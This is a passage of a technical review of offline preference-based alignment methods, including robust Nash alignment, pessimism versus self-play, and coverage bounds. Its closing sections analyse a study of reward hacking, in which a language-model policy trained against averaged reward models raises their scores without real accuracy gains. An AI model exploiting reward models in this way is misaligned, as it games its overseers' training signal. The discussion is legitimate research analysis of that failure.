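|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM | Qwen 1.5B | 0.01 | 70.8 | 57.7 | 49.2 |
| PairRM | Qwen 1.5B | 0.05 | 62.5 | 61.5 | 73.2 |
| Bradley–Terry | Qwen 1.5B | 0.01 | 49.6 | 50.6 | 76.4 |
| Bradley–Terry | Qwen 1.5B | 0.05 | 57.4 | 59.3 | 56.8 |
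| Bradley–Terry | Gemma 2B | 0.01 | 54.2 | 51.8 | 46.2 |
| Bradley–Terry | Gemma 2B | 0.05 | 64.0 | 72.0 | 58.3 |

The robust policy won 15 of the 18 comparisons, and the larger budget did better in seven of nine. Each figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points from the choice of posts, so two of the three results below 50% are ties, and the third, 46.2%, is a clear loss. Training did not use the judges, so this is the best evidence that the method helps.

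The cause of the improvement is less clear, because the robust method both alters the preferences and replaces Nash-MD's blended opponent with a trained one. A run with the trained opponent and unaltered preferences would separate the two effects, but Ahmed and colleagues don't report one.

The length and order of the summaries may also have influenced the judges. In all four published examples, the robust policy's summary is longer than Nash-MD's, and the paper gives no average lengths. The judging prompt puts the robust policy's summary first, while the published examples put it second. Gupta and colleagues judged each pair in both orders to cancel position bias, but this paper doesn't mention doing so.

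### How far this is offline pessimism

Weighting all pairs equally can reverse the intended effect of pessimism, which is to rely less on preferences backed by little data. Suppose A beat B in 700 of 1,000 comparisons, and C beat A in three of four. With $\rho = 0.1$, the adversary can lower A's win rate against B from 70% to 49%, and C's win rate against A from 75% to 54%. It can therefore reverse the preference based on 1,000 comparisons but not the one based on four.

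The adversary can change confident predictions even less. If the model wrongly predicts that an unfamiliar response wins 99% of the time, the same budget lowers this only to 92%. Neural networks can be overconfident about inputs unlike their training data, so the ball may add the least pessimism for unfamiliar responses, where an offline learner needs it most.

The sampled version has a similar weakness. P3O penalizes its adversary only for changing preferences on typical pairs, so the adversary can lower the scores of unfamiliar responses with little penalty. Ahmed and colleagues instead limit the adversary's changes on the responses that the policy and opponent currently generate, so lowering the score of an unfamiliar response counts as much toward the limit as lowering the score of a familiar one.

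The experiments can be seen as tests of whether a policy holds up when the judge changes. None of them tests offline pessimism directly, since none varies the amount of preference data or tracks the learned score alongside an independent measure of quality during training.

### Making the radius depend on the data

Ahmed and colleagues leave $\rho$ to the user but suggest that statistical error bounds could determine it for offline data. They cite Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, who study Bradley–Terry rewards that are linear in known features. Their bound has the form

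$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^\star\|_\Sigma \ \lesssim\ \sqrt{\frac{k + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_i z_i^\top,$$

where $\theta$ holds the $k$ reward weights, $z_i$ is the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison $i$, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure. The matrix $\Sigma$ makes the bound tight for differences that occur often in the data and loose for the rest. This gives the uncertainty a shape that a single number $\rho$ can't represent.

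A ball large enough for the worst-covered pair would be far too large for the others. Suppose one pair has no comparisons and an estimate of 50%. Allowing every possible value for that pair requires a radius of $\rho = \log 2 \approx 0.69$. With that radius, the adversary can also reverse a 90% preference, which requires only 0.51, even if a million comparisons support it.

A better repair weights each pair by its number of comparisons $n_{ij}$:

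$$\sum_{i<j} n_{ij}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat p_{ij}\,\|\,p_{ij}\big) \le B.$$

If $\hat p_{ij}$ is the observed win rate, the left side is how much worse $p$ fits the data than $\hat p_{ij}$ does, so this is a plausible set in the usual sense. With $B = 2$, the adversary can lower the 70% win rate from a thousand comparisons only to 67%, but it can lower the 75% win rate from four comparisons to 27%.

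However, this repair breaks the convergence proof. A pair with no comparisons has zero weight, so the coefficient $\gamma$ adds no curvature for that pair, and no finite $\gamma_{\min}$ makes $F$ jointly convex. The repair would also bring back the bias toward untested responses that Gupta and colleagues identified, because only a KL penalty restrains the opponent.

A data-dependent radius works in ordinary offline reinforcement learning. In *Achieving the Asymptotically Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xiong and Zou (2023) give each situation-action pair its own set of possible outcomes, with a radius that shrinks as observations accumulate. Because the sets are separate, computing the worst case takes only polynomial time. The method needs only single-policy coverage, and for large datasets its error shrinks at the best possible rate. Yue Wang co-wrote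 both this paper and the one on Robust Nash Alignment.

The result doesn't apply directly to preferences. Wang, Xiong and Zou assign zero reward to actions that never occur in the data, which makes the policy less likely to choose them. A comparison has no equally safe default, because a low win rate for one response means a high win rate for the other. Cui and Du showed that using a separate lower bound for each order of the comparison avoids this problem and keeps small games tractable, but the learner then needs unilateral coverage.

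Separate uncertainty sets alone don't make a method sensitive to the amount of data. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses separate sets in DPO. If the estimated preference is $q$, the least favourable value is $q \pm \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$, with whichever sign makes the loss larger, so finding it adds negligible computation. But $\rho$ is the same for every pair, however many votes it has. At $\rho = 0.1$, the estimate for a response that won seven of ten votes falls from 70% to 56%, while the estimate for one that won its only vote stays at 100%.

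Kim and colleagues defend a fixed radius by arguing that human judgments remain inconsistent no matter how many are collected. That is a good reason to hedge, but having too little data is a separate one. *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Blanchet, Lu and colleagues, 2023) addresses each with its own layer of pessimism. The first covers every model consistent with the data, and the second covers changes to each of those models after training. For preferences, the first layer would be a set of plausible models that shrinks with more comparisons. The second would be a ball of fixed radius around each model in that set, and it is the only layer Robust Nash Alignment has.

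The size of that second layer would still be a judgment call. *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (2022) also combines a penalty for limited data with a fixed radius for later changes, and leaves open how to tune that radius. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adjusts its budget during training according to the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. That divergence is at best a rough guide to coverage, for the same reason a KL penalty is. Adding the missing layer to a game would bring back a demanding requirement on the data, since Blanchet and colleagues need it to cover the robust equilibrium policy against every opponent, under the altered models as well as the original.

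## Offline self-play without pessimism

Ye and colleagues' pessimistic algorithm needs unilateral coverage, meaning data on the Nash policy paired with every possible opponent. In *Beyond Pessimism*, Zhang, Chen and Jiang prove that a learner with such data can drop pessimism. The learner fits one preference model, treats it as correct and solves the KL-regularized game by ordinary self-play, with no adversary, ensemble or plausible set. With $n$ comparisons, the upper bound on the duality gap is of order $1/n$, compared with $1/\sqrt n$ in the pessimistic analysis.

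This approach seriously challenges the need for pessimism, because it removes the part that makes the pessimistic algorithm so hard to run while requiring much the same coverage. But its guarantee weakens quickly as the regularization weight $\tau$ gets smaller, and language models are usually trained with a small $\tau$.

### Why small errors cost so little

A function is nearly flat around its maximum, so a small error in locating the maximum lowers the function's value by only about the square of the error. KL regularization gives the preference game this kind of curvature, so if the error in the learned preferences is of order $1/\sqrt n$, the resulting loss is of order $1/n$.

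To see how this works for one prompt, let $\pi^*$ be the Nash policy of the true regularized game and $\hat\pi$ that of the learned one. Let $E$ be the largest error that $\hat P$ makes about any response's win rate against $\pi^*$. The best response to an opponent $\pi$ is

$$b_\pi(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big(P(y \succ \pi)/\tau\big),$$

and $\pi^*$ is the best response to itself. The amount by which the worst true payoff of $\hat\pi$ falls short of 1/2 is exactly

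$$\tfrac12 - \min_{\pi'} J(\hat\pi,\pi') = \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,b_{\hat\pi}).$$

The last term is small when $\hat\pi$ is close to $\pi^*$, because the regularized best response changes gradually with the opponent. Let $d = \hat\pi - \pi^*$, and let $\|d\|_1$ be the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Changing the opponent from $\pi^*$ to $\hat\pi$ changes any response's win rate by at most $\tfrac12\|d\|_1$, so $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,b_{\hat\pi})$ is at most $\|d\|_1^2/(8\tau^2)$. Without regularization, a tiny change in the opponent could make the best response jump from one answer to another.

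Skew symmetry keeps $\hat\pi$ close to $\pi^*$. The function $\hat P - \tfrac12$ changes sign when two responses swap places. Subtracting the equilibrium conditions of the two games gives

$$\tau\big[\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\hat\pi)\big] = \sum_y d(y)\big[\hat P(y\succ\pi^*) - P(y\succ\pi^*)\big] + \sum_{y,y'} d(y)\,d(y')\,\hat P(y\succ y').$$

The double sum is zero. Swapping $y$ and $y'$ replaces $\hat P$ with $1-\hat P$, and the entries of $d$ add up to zero. What remains involves only errors in matches against $\pi^*$, so the data need not cover matches between $\hat\pi$ and other policies. The right side is at most $\|d\|_1 E$ and the left side is at least $\tau\|d\|_1^2$, which gives $\|d\|_1 \le E/\tau$. Putting the pieces together,

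$$\tfrac12 - \min_{\pi'} J(\hat\pi,\pi')\ \le\ \Big(\frac1\tau + \frac{1}{8\tau^3}\Big)E^2.$$

Zhang, Chen and Jiang's own proof has the same form, with a constant ten times larger on the cubic term.

### Coverage and the 1/n bound

The remaining step is to bound $E^2$ using the data. The coverage coefficient is

$$C_{\text{uni}} = \max_{\pi'}\ \mathbb E_{y\sim\pi^*,\,y'\sim\pi'}\left[\sup_{Q_1,Q_2}\frac{\big(Q_1(y\succ y') - Q_2(y\succ y')\big)^2}{\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\big[(Q_1-Q_2)^2\big]}\right],$$

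where $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are any two candidate preference models. It is at least as large as the coefficient of Ye and colleagues, because it picks the worst candidates separately for every pair of responses. The average of $E^2$ over prompts is at most $C_{\text{uni}}$ times the mean squared error of $\hat P$ on the data distribution. With a finite class of candidates that contains the truth, least squares keeps that error below about $11L/n$, where $L$ is again the logarithm of the number of candidates divided by $\delta$. The duality gap is therefore of order

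$$\Big(\frac1\tau+\frac1{\tau^3}\Big)\frac{C_{\text{uni}}\,L}{n}.$$

### The self-play algorithm

Solving the learned game exactly is impractical when there are many responses, so Zhang, Chen and Jiang approximate the solution by self-play:

1. Fit $\hat P$ to the recorded wins and losses by least squares.
2. Start from $\pi_0 = \pi_{\text{ref}}$.
3. For $t = 0, 1, \dots, T-1$, set $\eta_t = \frac{2}{\tau(t+2)}$ and update

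$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\ \propto\ \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta_t\tau}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta_t\tau}\,\exp\big(\eta_t\,\hat P(y\succ\pi_t)\big).$$

4. Return the last policy, $\pi_T$.

This is the usual KL-regularized self-play update with a particular step-size schedule. The first round moves directly to the best response against $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and later rounds take smaller steps. The paper gives separate updates for two players, but one policy is enough in a preference game.

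After $T$ rounds, $\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_T)$ is at most $2/(\tau^2(T+1))$. Zhang, Chen and Jiang state that the optimization error is then of order $1/T$, so a number of rounds proportional to $n/(C_{\text{uni}}L)$ makes it as small as the statistical error. Ignoring constants, this is about 6,000 rounds for $n = 10^6$ comparisons, $C_{\text{uni}} = 10$ and $L = 16.8$. Their detailed proof gives only order $1/\sqrt T$, which would make the number of rounds grow as $n^2$. The number of rounds still grows only linearly in $n$, because the shortfall depends on the square of the distance from equilibrium and all the policies stay within a bounded factor of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

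The theorem assumes exact updates, so it doesn't account for the errors from fitting a language model to sampled text by regression. Most published self-play runs for language models stop after three rounds. Zhang, Chen and Jiang report no experiments, either on language models or on small games.

### The constants at small τ

The table shows how many comparisons the tighter bound above requires for a shortfall of at most 0.05, with $L = 16.8$ and $C_{\text{uni}} = 1$. Under the same conditions, the pessimistic bound requires about 215,000 comparisons at every $\tau$.

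| $\tau$ | $\frac1\tau + \frac1{8\tau^3}$ | Comparisons needed without pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 4,200 |
| 0.1 | 135 | 500,000 |
| 0.01 | 125,100 | 460 million |
| 0.005 | 1 million | 3.7 billion |
| 0.00001 | $1.25\times10^{14}$ | $4.6\times10^{17}$ |

Ahmed et al. and Gupta et al. used the values in the last two rows for summarization. A $1/n$ bound eventually becomes tighter than a $1/\sqrt n$ bound, but this can take a very large number of comparisons. The two bounds cross at about 1.2 million comparisons when $\tau = 0.1$ and at about a trillion when $\tau = 0.01$. At a trillion, both already guarantee a shortfall below 0.003 percentage points.

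Some of this is probably looseness in the proof, but small $\tau$ causes real trouble too. Take three responses, a uniform $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\tau = 0.001$:

| | True probability | Comparisons | Learned probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ beats $y_2$ | 51% | 1,000 | 49% |
| $y_1$ beats $y_3$ | 60% | 1,000 | 60% |
| $y_2$ beats $y_3$ | 30% | 1 | 100% |

The true Nash policy almost always answers $y_1$, and the data cover its matches well, with $C_{\text{uni}}$ at about 2. An observed rate of 49% or less in the first row occurs by chance about 11% of the time. When it does, $y_2$ looks like the best response, and the learned Nash policy answers $y_2$ almost every time. This policy wins only 30% of its matches against $y_3$, so a two-point error on a well-covered pair has exposed the learner to a 70-point error on a pair with a single comparison.

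A pessimistic learner avoids this. If it allows an error of 0.05 on the pairs with a thousand comparisons, treats the remaining pair as unknown, and we ignore the tiny KL penalty, it answers $y_1$ 82% of the time and $y_2$ otherwise. No opponent then beats it more than 50.2% of the time. With more data, the learner without pessimism would also avoid the problem, since it would eventually learn that $y_1$ beats $y_2$, but pessimism helps before then.

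### Whether the KL penalty is already pessimistic

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization*, argue that the penalty is a form of implicit pessimism. They reason that each update multiplies the reference probability, so a response that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ almost never gives stays rare however highly the learned model rates it. They also extend the $1/n$ result to games with several steps, and leave language models to future work.

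At $\tau = 1$ this is right, because under the penalty a policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most $e$. At $\tau = 0.01$, a learned advantage of only 0.2 multiplies a response's relative odds by $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. Even at $\tau = 0.1$, the overrated, untested response in the earlier four-response example reached a probability of 71%.

That example violates unilateral coverage, so it doesn't contradict the theorem. It does show how much the theorem relies on that assumption, which rules out the untested responses that pessimism is meant to guard against. Without unilateral coverage, a pessimistic learner can still aim to compete with only the covered policies, as Gupta and colleagues' method does.

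### The target is the regularized equilibrium

The fast rate applies to the payoff that includes both players' KL penalties. A policy can be close to the equilibrium under this payoff and still have a low win rate against an opponent far from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

Suppose an opponent always gives the same response, and its log-probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is −300, which is not unusual for a long answer. At $\tau = 0.1$ the opponent's penalty is 30, while the win rate is always between 0 and 1, so the regularized guarantee gives no information about this match. Limiting the opponent's extra advantage to 0.05 requires $\tau$ to be about 0.00017. The bound then requires around 100 trillion comparisons to keep the estimation error below another 0.05.

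In general, the error in the plain win rate has two terms, one proportional to $\tau$ and the other to $1/(\tau^3 n)$. If the coverage coefficient stays fixed, choosing $\tau$ to balance them makes their sum shrink as $n^{-1/4}$, which is slower than the $n^{-1/2}$ rate of the pessimistic algorithm, which can set $\tau$ to zero. A developer who wants the model to stay near $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for its own sake, perhaps to preserve its writing style, may care about the regularized payoff, but one who uses the penalty only to prevent overoptimization has less reason to.

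### Pessimism can reach the same rate

The comparison between $1/n$ and $1/\sqrt n$ is partly a comparison between proofs, because Ye and colleagues derived an upper bound on their algorithm's error, and the actual error may shrink faster than the bound.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, study a learner that gives one response per prompt and receives a scalar reward. Their algorithm estimates the reward by least squares, subtracts an uncertainty penalty and computes the KL-regularized policy. Its error is of order $C L/(\tau n)$, where $C$ describes how well the data cover the optimal policy alone. Earlier $1/n$ results without pessimism required the data to cover every policy. The curvature of the KL penalty therefore produces the $1/n$ rate with or without pessimism, and pessimism reduces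 the coverage requirement. A nearly matching lower bound shows that some dependence on single-policy coverage is unavoidable with a KL penalty.

The dependence on $\tau$ is also much milder. At $\tau = 0.01$, $1/\tau$ is 100, while the combined factor in the game is 125,100. Part of the difference arises because this setting has no opponent whose behaviour changes with the learner's. Zhao and colleagues extend the result to pairwise comparisons, but only under Bradley–Terry, so it doesn't yet support the case for pessimism when preferences are cyclic.

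Their paper also supports the case for omitting pessimism. If the penalty comes from a strongly convex function, as the χ² penalty does, the error is of order $1/n$ with no pessimism and no coverage condition. This is plausible because such a penalty limits how far the policy can raise any response's probability. The result assumes that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ produced the data, and it again measures success by the regularized objective. Still, it suggests that anyone replacing explicit pessimism with regularization should consider penalties other than KL.

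### Games with conflicting interests

*Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) proves a $1/n$ rate for games with any number of players whose interests need not be opposed. It attributes the fast rate to the players' independent choices rather than to skew symmetry. Each player's learned policy is its best response in the learned game, so the leading errors cancel. Because finding a Nash equilibrium in such games is computationally hard, the paper also gives a self-play method for finding a weaker equilibrium, in which players may coordinate, with an error of order $1/\sqrt n + 1/T$.

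Their coverage condition pairs every possible deviation with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ instead of the unknown equilibrium, so a learner can at least estimate whether the data satisfy it. The drawback is a factor of $e^{m/\tau}$ for $m$ players, which is about 485 million with two players and $\tau = 0.1$. This paper has no experiments either.

### A test of conservative training

The theoretical papers argue that pessimism is unnecessary. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) go further in *Pessimism's Paradox*, an ICML workshop paper, and argue that conservative training can do harm. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on UltraFeedback at three values of $\tau$. They then trained each model further by policy gradient against the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models, also fitted to UltraFeedback. The prompts were GSM8K mathematics problems, which let them track the share of correct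 answers separately from the learned reward.

They call this second phase online because the model generates new responses, but no new preference labels entered the training.

To measure reward hacking, they divided the learned reward and the accuracy each by the absolute value of its starting value, then subtracted the scaled accuracy from the scaled reward. The damage score sums this gap over the training steps where it is positive.

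| $\tau$ in DPO | Damage score | Mean disagreement among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The damage rises with $\tau$. Sahoo and colleagues propose that a strong penalty concentrates the policy on a narrow range of responses. The reward models' scores differ more in that range, and further training quickly leads to responses that some of the models score too high. With less variety, the policy also has fewer ways to reach real improvements.

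Their measurements support only part of this chain. Disagreement rises, but the policies' entropy, which measures how varied their word choices are, was between 0.81 and 0.82 at all three settings. The most conservative policy even gained a little entropy in the second phase. Its responses were closer to the reward models' training data than the least conservative policy's were, although the paper concludes that responses outside that data are to blame.

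The supporting proof also has a mistake. According to the proposition, entropy falls as $\tau$ rises, but the derivation ends with the opposite sign. The derivation also omits a term, and the quantity labeled entropy is minus the KL divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It therefore shows only the undisputed point that a stronger penalty keeps the policy closer to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

### How much the damage score can show

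The ordering comes from one run per setting. Three unrelated numbers fall in increasing order one time in six, so the perfect rank correlation Sahoo and colleagues report is weak evidence. They also fit a curve with three free parameters to the three scores and use it to derive a recommended limit of 1.082 for $\tau$. Such a curve can pass exactly through three rising points like these whatever the true relationship is, and they acknowledge that the perfect fit means little.

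The way the score is calculated may have produced the ordering. The gap was negative for most of training, meaning that accuracy rose more than the learned reward relative to their starting values. It reached about −3 million for the least conservative model, which had the lowest $\tau$. The most likely explanation is that this model answered no problem correctly in the first evaluation, so the formula divided later accuracy by a tiny constant meant to prevent division by zero. Any correct answer would then push the gap far below zero, and because the damage score ignores negative values, the model may have received a low score as a result.

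The second phase also differed between runs. It had its own penalty, whose base weight (before an adjustment for each batch) was proportional to the $\tau$ used in DPO. This weight was nearly eight times larger for the most conservative model than for the least conservative one, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the starting model and the penalty. Repeating the experiment with the same second phase for every model, several seeds and plain accuracy curves would be much more informative.

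A defender of pessimism could reply more simply that "conservatism" in this experiment means the weight of the DPO penalty, and that none of the three models used an estimate of uncertainty about preferences. The second phase could have used the disagreement among the reward models as such an estimate, but it trained on their plain average. If disagreement identifies the responses that training exploits, subtracting it from the reward is the obvious thing to try.

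The warning about the penalty is still plausible. The second phase measured distance from the new DPO model rather than the original one, so staying close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the first phase did not directly limit how the policy changed in the second.
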